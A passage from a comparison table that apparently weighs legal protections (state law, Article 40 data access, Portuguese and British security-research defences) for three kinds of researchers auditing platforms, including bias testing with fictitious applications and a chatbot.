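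| State law | Could remove state charges, but not federal ones | Could void the terms B breaks; account closure remains unless the law forbids it | Same as B |
| Article 40 as it stands | Little use, because it gives access to data for approved studies | Data from very large platforms only, with no right to send fictitious applications | Only if the chatbot is a designated service and the regulator approves |
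| Portugal's defence | Good fit if A copies very little and reports immediately | Probably none, because bias is not a security vulnerability | Probably none, for the same reason |
| British defence as described in May 2026 | None, because it covers only scanning by accredited people | None | None |
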